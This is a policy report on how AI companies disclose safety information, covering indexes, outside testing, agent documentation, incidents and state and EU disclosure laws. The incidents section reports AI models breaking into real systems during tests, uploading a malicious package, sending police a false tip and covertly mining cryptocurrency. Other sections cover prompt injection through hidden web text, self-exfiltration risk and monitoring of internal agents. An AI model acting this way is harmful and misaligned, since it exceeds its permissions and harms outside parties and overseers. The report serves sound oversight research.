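Ten of the 13 companies disclose nothing about the energy used, carbon emitted or water consumed in training their models. The exceptions are IBM, Writer and Meta, and Meta discloses only carbon emissions.

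Meta reported that training Llama 4 produced 1,999 tonnes of emissions based on the electricity grids where the computers ran, and zero after accounting for the clean electricity it buys to match its use. Both methods are standard, so anyone comparing two companies needs to check that they used the same one.

Neither figure includes the emissions from running the model after release. Some companies publish the footprint of an average prompt, but most companies don't say how many prompts they handle. Without that number, readers can't calculate the total, which can be large even when the footprint per prompt is tiny.

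### How much IBM's score proves

IBM earned all 34 points on inputs and 95 overall, so a company can evidently publish these facts and stay in business. But IBM probably has less to lose than most companies from rivals who copy its methods or people who sue over its data. Stanford HAI therefore goes too far when it concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and not on industry-wide incentives.

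IBM's customers also give it a reason to be open. A firm that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it will ask about data and testing. The four companies that Wan and colleagues class as selling to businesses average 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. However, Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39.

Close rivals make a fairer comparison than IBM. Meta published a carbon figure but Google and Amazon did not, although all three are rich companies that train models on their own computers. Anthropic earned three of the five points on usage data, OpenAI one and Google none. These companies compete for the same customers, so competition can't fully explain why some disclose facts that others don't.

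Lawsuits may explain companies' silence about training data, and competition may explain their silence about computing power. But neither easily explains why the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI don't say whether asking for deletion also removes a user's data from the training set.

### Who tests models before release

The best evidence on outside testing comes from the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 edition, where four of the nine companies describe such tests.

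| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark |
| Outside testers | UK AI Security Institute | UK and US government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and four others |
| Deepest access | Unreleased version, with its full reasoning text | Version without training to refuse harmful requests | Version without the relevant safety filters | Version without training to refuse harmful requests |
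| Does the company pay? | Not disclosed | Offers to pay all; some decline | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Who controls publication of pre-release results? | Testers may publish after company review | Testers need OpenAI's approval | Google DeepMind writes a summary | Not disclosed |
| Did testing finish before wide internal use? | Not disclosed | No | Not disclosed | Yes |

Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside tests. The Institute found no public mention of any at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, and xAI's system card doesn't specify any.

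A model that refuses dangerous requests can look harmless even if it contains the knowledge to help with them. Testers can measure that knowledge if they get a version without refusal training. OpenAI and Meta gave testers such a version, which is the third of five levels of access on the questionnaire. Neither reported giving the fourth level, which lets testers train the model further, as someone who stole a copy could. Testers also had little time. The longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

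Payment alone is a poor reason to dismiss a test, since companies also pay their financial auditors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say that payment never depends on the result. Control over publication is the bigger worry, because a company that can edit or withhold a report can hide a bad finding whether or not it paid for the test. OpenAI's testers can publish freely about a model once it is on sale, but need approval to disclose findings from before then. METR, one of those testers, said it had not changed its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review. That is reassuring about one report, and other testers could usefully publish similar statements.

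No company commissions an independent review of its safety tests, in which outsiders would check the methods and the company's interpretation of the results. For example, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 doesn't have a plausible chance of reaching OpenAI's "High" level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI published its reasons, but nobody independent has checked the records behind them.

### What companies test for

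The Institute found test results on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and deceptive behaviour for the four companies in the table. It found no tests of manipulation for GPT-5.5 or Muse Spark, and none of automated research for xAI's Grok 4.1. It found no dangerous-capability assessments for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. These four companies may run some privately, but a customer who downloads one of their models has no results to consult.

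No company reported a human uplift trial for the flagship model that the Institute reviewed. These trials measure how much an AI model helps people with a risky task by comparing people who use the model with people who don't. Anthropic had run two for its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, and an outside laboratory had run one that included Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Institute found no mention of a randomised trial by OpenAI since its GPT-5 system card.

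Trials with people are slow and companies release new models every few months, so expecting a trial for each release would be unreasonable. But a result for an older model is weak evidence about a more capable successor. A sensible minimum would be for companies to name, in each system card, the latest model that went through a trial and explain why its result still applies to the new one.

Some published tests have also become too easy. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scores at or near the maximum on OpenAI's professional-level hacking puzzles, and Anthropic says the newest models do the same on nearly all of its own tests of this type. Such a score shows that a model is dangerous enough to need harder tests, but doesn't show how dangerous it is.

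### Use inside the company before release

Staff often use a new model widely before the public can. This internal use can be risky because the model may work directly on the company's code and research. OpenAI told the Institute that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could plausibly copy itself outside the company or sabotage research if it tended to behave that way. OpenAI says it has no evidence that GPT-5.5 has this tendency.

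Outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after a period of wide use within OpenAI. Their tests could still influence the release, but came too late to prevent harm inside the company during that period. Meta answered that outside tests of Muse Spark finished before wide internal use. The Institute's main text calls OpenAI the only company to disclose the order of outside testing and internal use, although its evidence table includes Meta's reply.

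OpenAI also described how it monitors its internal coding agents. A second model reads each agent's full conversation, including its reasoning, and alerts staff to actions that may go against a user's intentions or company policy. This is more than most companies disclose. But OpenAI gave no figure for how many bad actions the second model misses, and a questionnaire can't establish one.

### AI agents

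Safety information is scarcer for agents than for the models underneath them. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, only four have their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One of the paper's case studies counts only two, leaving out Codex and Claude Code. The developers of 25 agents disclose no results from internal safety tests. The team found documented outside testing for three agents, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, and found no information about outside testing for 23.

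A test of the model alone can't replace these documents, because an agent can also send emails, change files or buy things, and its behaviour depends on the tools and permissions its developer has added. Responsibility is often split as well. For example, HubSpot's agents run on OpenAI's models and HubSpot's platform, while the customer decides what the agent may do, so none of the three sees the whole system.

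The team looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Information was missing from 66% of entries for agents that businesses use to automate their work, 60% for agents that operate a web browser, and 44% for chat products. Browser agents tend to act with the least supervision. Perplexity's Comet, for instance, carries out a task without pausing for approval. The team found no safety tests specific to Comet, though security researchers had shown that attackers could give it commands through text hidden in a web page.

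A company's openness about its model doesn't guarantee openness about its agents. IBM scored 95 for Granite, but its watsonx agent is one of four that Staufer and colleagues found had no documented way for users to stop them while they work.

The reviewers found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents, including Claude Code, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot Studio. The other 22 aren't necessarily safer, because researchers and journalists examine famous products most closely, and a little-known agent can have serious faults that nobody has reported.

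### Incidents

Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between 30 July and 9 September 2026 show how much reviewers can miss. In these incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, as Anthropic describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly despite signs that the systems were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done.

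On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, including those of US government agencies. It called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (2026).

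No index would have recorded these incidents before Anthropic disclosed them. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, eight weeks before the first disclosure, and its indicator covers only incidents that are already public. Staufer and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in December 2025, and they study products on the market, not a developer's internal tests. Wan and colleagues ask whether companies disclose security incidents and misuse, but Claude acted during Anthropic's own tests, and no outsider was misusing it. Some laws now set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but reviewers who rely on public evidence still have to wait until incidents are made public.

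An index can record an internal incident once the company publishes it. The Institute's evidence includes the case of an Alibaba agent that, during training, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall caught it, and the researchers described it in a paper. Reviewers credited Alibaba with addressing the problem properly. The same entry also lists emergency measures as Alibaba's questionnaire answers, but Alibaba never returned the questionnaire. The measures match Z.ai's answers, so someone probably put them in the wrong row.

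Other incidents become public because someone outside the company finds them or gets hurt. The security firm Wiz discovered that DeepSeek had left more than a million records, including users' chats, open to anyone online. At OpenAI, twelve employees reportedly judged from a user's ChatGPT conversations that other people were in imminent danger, and recommended alerting the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI then apologised and loosened its criteria for contacting the police.

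A simple count of incidents would therefore penalize companies that look for problems and admit them. Anthropic's list is long partly because the company investigated. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar cases, in which their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

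Reviewers could instead record when each incident happened, when the company noticed it and when it told the public. They could also ask every company whether it has searched its test records for similar cases. A company that answers "we searched and found none" has given much better evidence than one that merely has no known incidents.

### How people use the models

No company publishes detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a hundred reports of harm mean a rare fault or a common one. Anthropic has gone furthest towards showing what people use a model for. It has published an analysis of a million consumer conversations and another of the work tasks people give Claude, and Wan and colleagues call the company a leader in this area. Outsiders still depend on Anthropic's own categories, because they can't read the conversations.

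Reviewers can learn more about military contracts than about military use. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. The US Defense Department announced an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic publicly refused to allow "any lawful use" of its models, insisting on limits for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied, however, that the US military used Claude in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

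### What has changed since 2023

Because the indicators have changed, individual facts are a better guide to trends than scores. Training data, computing power and impact were already among the weakest subjects in 2023. In 2024 several companies disclosed for the first time how much computing they had used, or said that they employed no people to create training data. Some of this information is no longer disclosed, including AI21 Labs' computing figures. Only about half of the companies in the 2025 edition describe the stages of training, fewer than before.

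By contrast, companies have disclosed more about how they protect model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues found public information on this from only five of 16 companies at the end of 2024. A year later, Wan and colleagues found enough to meet their criteria from eight of 13. The two reviews used different lists of companies and different criteria, but Wan and colleagues say that some companies disclosed new information in response to their request. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both had cited security as a reason for not disclosing information on other subjects.

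More companies now name their outside testers. The 2025 Transparency Index found that Google and Meta did not disclose whom they had hired to assess risks. By June 2026 both had named them, and Meta's list was among the longest.

The trend for agents is harder to judge because the first AI Agent Index, from 2024, covered more systems, including some from universities, and used different criteria from the later edition. Staufer and colleagues report serious gaps in safety information in both editions, but can't show whether the gaps have grown.

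## Using disclosures and audits that the law requires

Until recently, AI companies in the United States could legally ignore reviewers. Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish some of the information reviewers look for. New York and Illinois have passed laws that copy much of its wording, and the European Union's AI Act has its own rules. These laws give reviewers new evidence, but companies must report much of the information only to regulators. The laws also leave out many of the subjects that companies are least open about.

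### Who has to report

The three state laws share their main definitions. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Large developers have most of the duties. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, but none of the laws sets a fine for those that don't.

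Outsiders often can't tell which companies meet these definitions, because few companies disclose how much computing they used. The California Legislature told the state's Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify who meets the definitions when it recommends changes to them. New York and Illinois have a more direct remedy, since each must publish a list of the large developers that have registered. New York had opened registration by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

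Some of the least open companies may never appear on those lists. It is unclear whether Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral has trained a model above the computing threshold. xAI, by contrast, is almost certainly a large developer, because its owner SpaceX counts as an affiliate. In 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Doing the same today with a model above the threshold would break California law unless xAI published the required facts elsewhere.

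The table compares the state laws with the EU's rules. The New York column follows the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
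| Who has the main duties | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable |
| What they must publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training content |
| What they may withhold | Trade secrets; details that would harm security or public safety | The same | The same | Trade secrets and other confidential information |
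| What only regulators receive | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | The same | The same | Technical documentation; incident reports |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | "Without undue delay" |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; anonymous internal channel | No section on them | As in California | EU Whistleblowing Directive |
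| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's highest fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year. It is a much smaller share for the companies at the top of the AI Safety Index, so a single fine would matter mainly because of the bad publicity.

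### What the public can read

A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside testers, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from internal use. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This should help reviewers interpret changes such as the weakened promises to pause.

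California and New York word their framework requirements slightly differently, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks as identical. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's regulator therefore has a stronger basis for rejecting a vague document.

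A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new model, including their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include the summary in the system card. Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which could save index teams some searching.

Companies may redact these documents, but they must keep the full version for five years. They must also describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. That description shows a reviewer that the information exists, so the reviewer can record it as "withheld", which is more precise than "not known".

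SB 53 also makes some voluntary statements better evidence. It bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The ban isn't limited to documents the law requires, so it should cover a system card, a blog post or an answer to the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith and doesn't cover subjects such as wages or energy. Still, a large developer now risks a fine if it lies to a reviewer about having tested a model for help with biological weapons.

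### What only regulators see

The laws require a company to publish a report when it makes a model available to others. While only its own staff use the model, the company sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the company can choose the other schedule itself, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it.

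The public can't obtain these summaries, or reports of serious incidents, through public-records requests. The states will publish yearly reports with anonymised totals, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These totals could show that incidents are happening, but an index can't use them to tell which companies were involved. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help smaller states but not outside reviewers.

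Ownership statements may be easier to get. When a large developer registers in New York or Illinois, it must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or at least 50% if its shares trade publicly. Neither act lists these statements among the records it exempts from public-records requests, so a researcher could ask for them, though a more general exemption may apply. Ownership isn't the same as voting power, but it would add detail to index entries that now read only "For-profit company".

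### Incidents that fall outside the definition

The state laws share a narrow definition of a critical safety incident. It covers:

- theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one event
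- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

On the most natural reading of California's SB 53, a model can break into another company's computers without causing a reportable incident. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026 probably didn't qualify, since Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and reported no injuries. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 also failed to cover a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, considers the gap a mistake. The governor had earlier vetoed a broader bill. The New York and Illinois laws set a shorter reporting deadline but have the same gap.

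California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless opened a formal investigation in August into an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI in November. The office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) refers in its headline to public nuisance, an older legal concept that doesn't depend on SB 53.

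These are still allegations, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, and some of them may become public at trial. The case could give reviewers better evidence about OpenAI's testing than any document SB 53 requires.

### What an Illinois audit can establish

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting 1 January 2028. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and any other materials it reasonably needs, though the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking.

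The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material departures and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the act doesn't define "internal controls", so two auditors could apply different standards. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state also receives the redacted copy.

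This audit comes closer than anything else in these laws to giving outsiders a comparison of a company's promises with its records, which desk research can't provide. But it tests whether the company complies with its framework, not whether the framework is any good, so a company that promises little can pass easily. The audit also covers only one section of the act, which deals with frameworks, model reports and false statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them. The act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so readers may wait until late 2028 or longer for a report.

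California considered a weaker requirement. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a draft of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, with only a summary going to the attorney general and nothing to the public. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the bill passed.

### The EU's rules

The AI Act covers more companies than the state laws do. It applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, so Mistral has duties whatever its revenue. Extra duties on severe risks normally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold. But the Act requires companies to publish less about safety. The main document they must publish is a summary of the content used for training. Providers must give technical documentation, which includes the energy used in training, to the European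 Commission's AI Office if it asks.

The July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model that could pose severe risks. They agree to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce those risks, which gives them a lot of discretion. The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model, which could include some break-ins outside the American definition, though again only the regulator would learn of them.

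Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both must still obey the Act, so a reviewer who marks a company down for not signing should treat that decision as a policy position, not as evidence that the company breaks the law.

### What companies have filed so far

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that reviewers usually grade, as a separate voluntary policy. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026 with a Frontier Governance Framework, according to the technology site TensorFeed. The site argues that companies can revise the voluntary document at any time but can't quietly retreat from the one the law requires.

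Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a promise in the compliance document has legal force, while the same promise in a voluntary policy may not. Reviewers should therefore record which document each promise comes from. However, a court may reject the companies' distinction between the two kinds of document, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also describes the voluntary policies well.

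Early assessments of SB 53 focus on its design. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is largely right, and reviewers already use much the same sources. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) goes too far in calling the result merely "disclosure of intent", because companies must also publish summaries of test results and follow the frameworks they publish.

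Regulators are only starting to build the capacity to check companies' disclosures. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), just over three months before the state's law takes effect. The office can also write rules that require companies to publish more. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices may matter beyond the state. New York and Illinois have already copied California's definitions, including the narrow one for incidents.

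### Comparison with the Hiroshima reports

The OECD's voluntary Hiroshima Process reports have two advantages over the disclosures that state laws require. Any organisation can take part, including smaller firms that the state laws do not cover. Participants also answer a common set of questions, so readers can compare companies' answers directly. Under the state laws, each company designs its own framework, so readers first have to find where it covers each topic.

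A company can stay out of the Hiroshima Process without penalty. Reports under the Process describe an organisation's general practices, while the state laws require new information with every major model. A reviewer might start with the OECD reports to learn how a company trains its staff in risk management, but the legally required reports are better for finding test results on a newly released model.

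California's ban on false statements should also apply if a frontier developer misleads readers about catastrophic risk in its Hiroshima report.

### Five indicators under the new laws

The table takes five questions from the existing reviews and shows where a reviewer could now find the answer for a large developer.

| Question | Review | Legal filing | Illinois audit | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
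| Does the company publish risk test results when it releases a model? | Transparency Index | Yes, in summary | Could check the summary against records | Filing |
| How far do outside testers take part? | AI Safety Index | Yes, but names and payment are optional | Could examine the contracts | Filing, in part |
| Does it assess risks before wide internal use? | AI Safety Index | States the policy; the assessments are confidential | Could check whether staff followed the policy | Audit |
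| How good is its whistleblowing policy? | AI Safety Index | No duty to publish it | Outside the required scope | Neither |
| How much energy did training use? | Transparency Index | Not in the US; only the regulator can ask in the EU | No | Neither |

The change is largest for the results of risk assessments. Most companies in the 2025 Transparency Index didn't publish these when they released their models. California law now requires large developers to do so, but only for catastrophic risks, so a company can still say nothing about whether its chatbot encourages self-harm.

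Reviewers can infer something about a company's whistleblowing channel from the law, even if the company hasn't published a policy. California requires large developers to give certain staff an anonymous channel and to send monthly updates to whoever made the report, which implies some way to reply. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 0 out of 10 for whether investigators can reply to anonymous reports. That score more likely reflects what OpenAI has disclosed than what it does, because having no way to reply would probably break the law. These protections cover only employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents, so other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

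Disclosure laws partly cover training data. California has a law, separate from SB 53, that requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, and the EU requires a summary. These requirements apply whether or not a company answers an index's questions, so both documents are worth checking for before a reviewer records "none found".

### Whether compulsory reporting works better

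The case for requiring disclosure by law starts with the companies that don't respond to voluntary requests. The California Legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. The indexes support this, since most of the companies that Wan and colleagues contacted in 2025 sent no report. Under a mandate, a company can't decline because its staff are too busy. Companies that disclose first also aren't put at a disadvantage, because their rivals have to disclose the same things.

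One objection is that companies will write only what the law requires. SB 53 encourages them to match or exceed the industry's best practice but doesn't require it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the stricter state proposals failed, while modest ones that match what the industry already does became law. If so, the laws will change little at the companies that were already most open. They may change more at a company like xAI, whose past practice fell below the legal minimum. That minimum may not last, because the federal government wants a national law that could override state laws.

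So far, little evidence suggests that compulsory reports have replaced voluntary ones. The Future of Life Institute received as many completed questionnaires in Summer 2026 as it had just before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic answered one question about emergency measures by pointing to its frameworks, the kind of substitution critics fear, but the numbers are too small to reveal a trend.

A more serious problem is that the law makes precise promises risky. A large developer that writes "we will delay the release" can be fined if it doesn't delay, but it runs almost no such risk if it writes "we may consider a delay". Company lawyers now have a reason to prefer the weaker wording, even though SaferAI's scoring gives more credit for the firm promise. A low public score is one of the few things that might persuade companies to overrule their lawyers.

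## Checking the reviewers and the effects of their ratings

Reviewers ask companies who controls them, what they leave out and how they handle mistakes, and readers can ask the reviewers much the same questions. The table covers five questions about the producers of the two largest indexes.

| Question | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for it? | The Future of Life Institute, from donations | The paper names no funder; the host centre at Stanford has partnerships with Google and IBM |
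| What do its producers campaign for? | AI regulation, and a ban on superintelligence for now | More disclosure, by law if necessary |
| Who chose the scorers? | The Institute picked seven outside experts | The team scored the companies itself |
| Are the data and reasons public? | The evidence and average grades are; individual grades aren't | Yes, for each indicator |
| How do mistakes get corrected? | Readers can email suggestions | Companies check draft and final reports |

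### The Future of Life Institute's ties and campaigns

The Future of Life Institute's largest donation came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, who gave cryptocurrency then worth several hundred million dollars. Buterin doesn't run an AI company, but other people connected with the Institute have closer ties to the companies it rates. Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Another founder, Victoria Krakovna, has worked as a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Elon Musk gave the Institute $10 million in 2015, eight years before starting xAI.

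The grades don't follow these ties in any obvious way, since Anthropic comes first but xAI gets an F. The Institute's staff also don't give the grades. Still, one of the Institute's founders invested in Anthropic, and the Institute doesn't mention this when it explains its method. A short declaration of such ties would let readers judge for themselves.

The Institute also campaigns on AI policy. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. In October 2025 it organised the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Endorsing this statement and answering the Institute's questionnaire are two of the ten indicators of information sharing in the AI Safety Index.

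The endorsement indicator fits badly under information sharing. An endorsement may publicly commit a company to restraint, as the Institute argues, but a company can oppose a ban and still tell the public everything it knows about the risks. The indicator also rewards companies for agreeing with their reviewer. The questionnaire indicator is easier to defend because the Institute publishes the answers and everyone can use them.

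These two indicators probably have little effect on the ranking. If a panel member weighted all ten indicators equally, these two would add at most 0.13 points on the four-point scale (4 × 2/10 ÷ 6 domains). Only one pair of neighbouring companies is that close: Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart. Z.ai answered the questionnaire and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba did neither, so the two indicators may well determine which company comes fifth. Panel members choose their own weights, though, so the effect could be larger or zero.

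The Institute says it chose the panel for expertise and a lack of conflicts of interest. It publishes short biographies of the members but no declarations of interests. Some members hold strong public positions on the subject they grade. David Krueger initiated a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation and supported Musk's attempt in court to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Expertise and strong opinions often go together in this field, so neutral experts might be hard to find. But the Institute could include a few experts who doubt that advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.

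The Institute's main safeguard is that the panel, not its staff, sets the grades. It also publishes the evidence the panel saw and concedes that members' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments". But the Institute still chooses the companies and indicators, gathers the evidence, describes what each grade means and writes the summary that most people read.

Readers have better reason to trust the order in which the Safety Index ranks companies than the level of their grades. The Transparency Index team has no part in the Institute's campaigns and ranks the companies in a similar order, but this doesn't support the Safety Index's low grades. The Institute set the standard for an F, and an organisation that wants regulation gains more from finding that the whole industry is failing than from any one company's rank.

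### The Transparency Index team's ties

Wan and colleagues publish a statement of interests for each author. The most important entry is that Kevin Klyman, a lead author, started a job at Google in October 2025. The team says it had finished all the scores by then, that Klyman took no further part, and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

These are sensible safeguards, but a conflict of interest can begin before a new job starts. Hiring often takes weeks or months, and the team was discussing draft scores with Google and its competitors in August and September. Wan and colleagues don't say when Klyman began talking to Google or whether he scored its report. Google's final score of 41, six points lower than the year before, shows no sign of favouritism. A clearer rule would require anyone who enters job talks with a rated company to stop scoring immediately.

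Other authors have business ties to AI companies or used to work for them. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, which sells access to open models that other companies have developed, and consulted for Microsoft until May 2023. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until 2020, and Shayne Longpre interned at Google in 2022 and 2024.

The host centre's partnership with IBM deserves more attention, because IBM got the highest score in the Index's history. The team says such partnerships did not affect the results. Another researcher could check this by scoring IBM's answers again, since the answers and the definitions of the indicators are public. Nobody outside the Safety Index's panel can check its grades in this way.

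The statement covers jobs but not joint research. Nestor Maslej, another of the authors, wrote Stanford's 2025 AI Index report with Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, and others. Shoham was also one of AI21 Labs' two contacts with the Transparency Index team, and the company gained more points during the review period than any other. Nothing suggests that the connection caused the gain, but a statement of interests should list recent co-authors at rated companies.

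The reviewers' policy work can also affect how readers take their findings. Wan and colleagues disclose that Bommasani was one of 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice. They also report that companies that signed the Code, in full or in part, scored 11.2 points higher on average than companies that didn't. Without IBM, the gap shrinks to about four points, which weakens the case that the Code attracts more open companies.

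Dan Hendrycks, who has advised xAI, was one of its contacts for the Transparency Index. He also directs the Center for AI Safety, which supplies some of the benchmark results that the Safety Index uses to grade current harms. xAI got an F in that domain, so the connection evidently didn't raise its grade.

The Transparency Index team thanks three outside researchers for reviewing its 2025 indicators, including Nathan Lambert, who had accused the first edition of distorting transparency.

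### Correcting mistakes

Both indexes contain errors. Wan and colleagues give the average score of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta as 30 in one place and 25.3 in another. Their published scores show that 30 is right, and the lower figure may come from an earlier draft. The Future of Life Institute writes that no company exceeds a C- for existential safety, although the highest grade in its table is a D+.

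Neither mistake changes a ranking, but people quote sentences like these without checking the tables. The Institute invites suggestions by email but describes no procedure for correcting a published edition. All 13 companies in the Transparency Index publish a change log for their models, and the Institute could publish one for its grades.

### Whether ratings change what companies do

The best evidence that an index can change companies' behavior comes from the second edition of the Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues report that in 2024 companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Every company the team had also assessed in 2023 published something new. AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha got about half of their points from new information. Some companies also set up internal procedures for preparing their reports.

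The Index very probably caused most of these disclosures, because the companies made them in reports that the team had asked for. But a company can disclose a practice without improving it. For example, several companies clarified in their reports that they employed no people to create training data, and this disclosure didn't change how anyone worked.

The effect also didn't last everywhere. In 2025 half as many companies sent reports, none of them for the first time. Scores fell too, partly because companies disclosed less. Even AI21 Labs withheld some kinds of figures it had published a year earlier. A company may find a first report easy to approve and then become more cautious once competitors and lawyers have read it.

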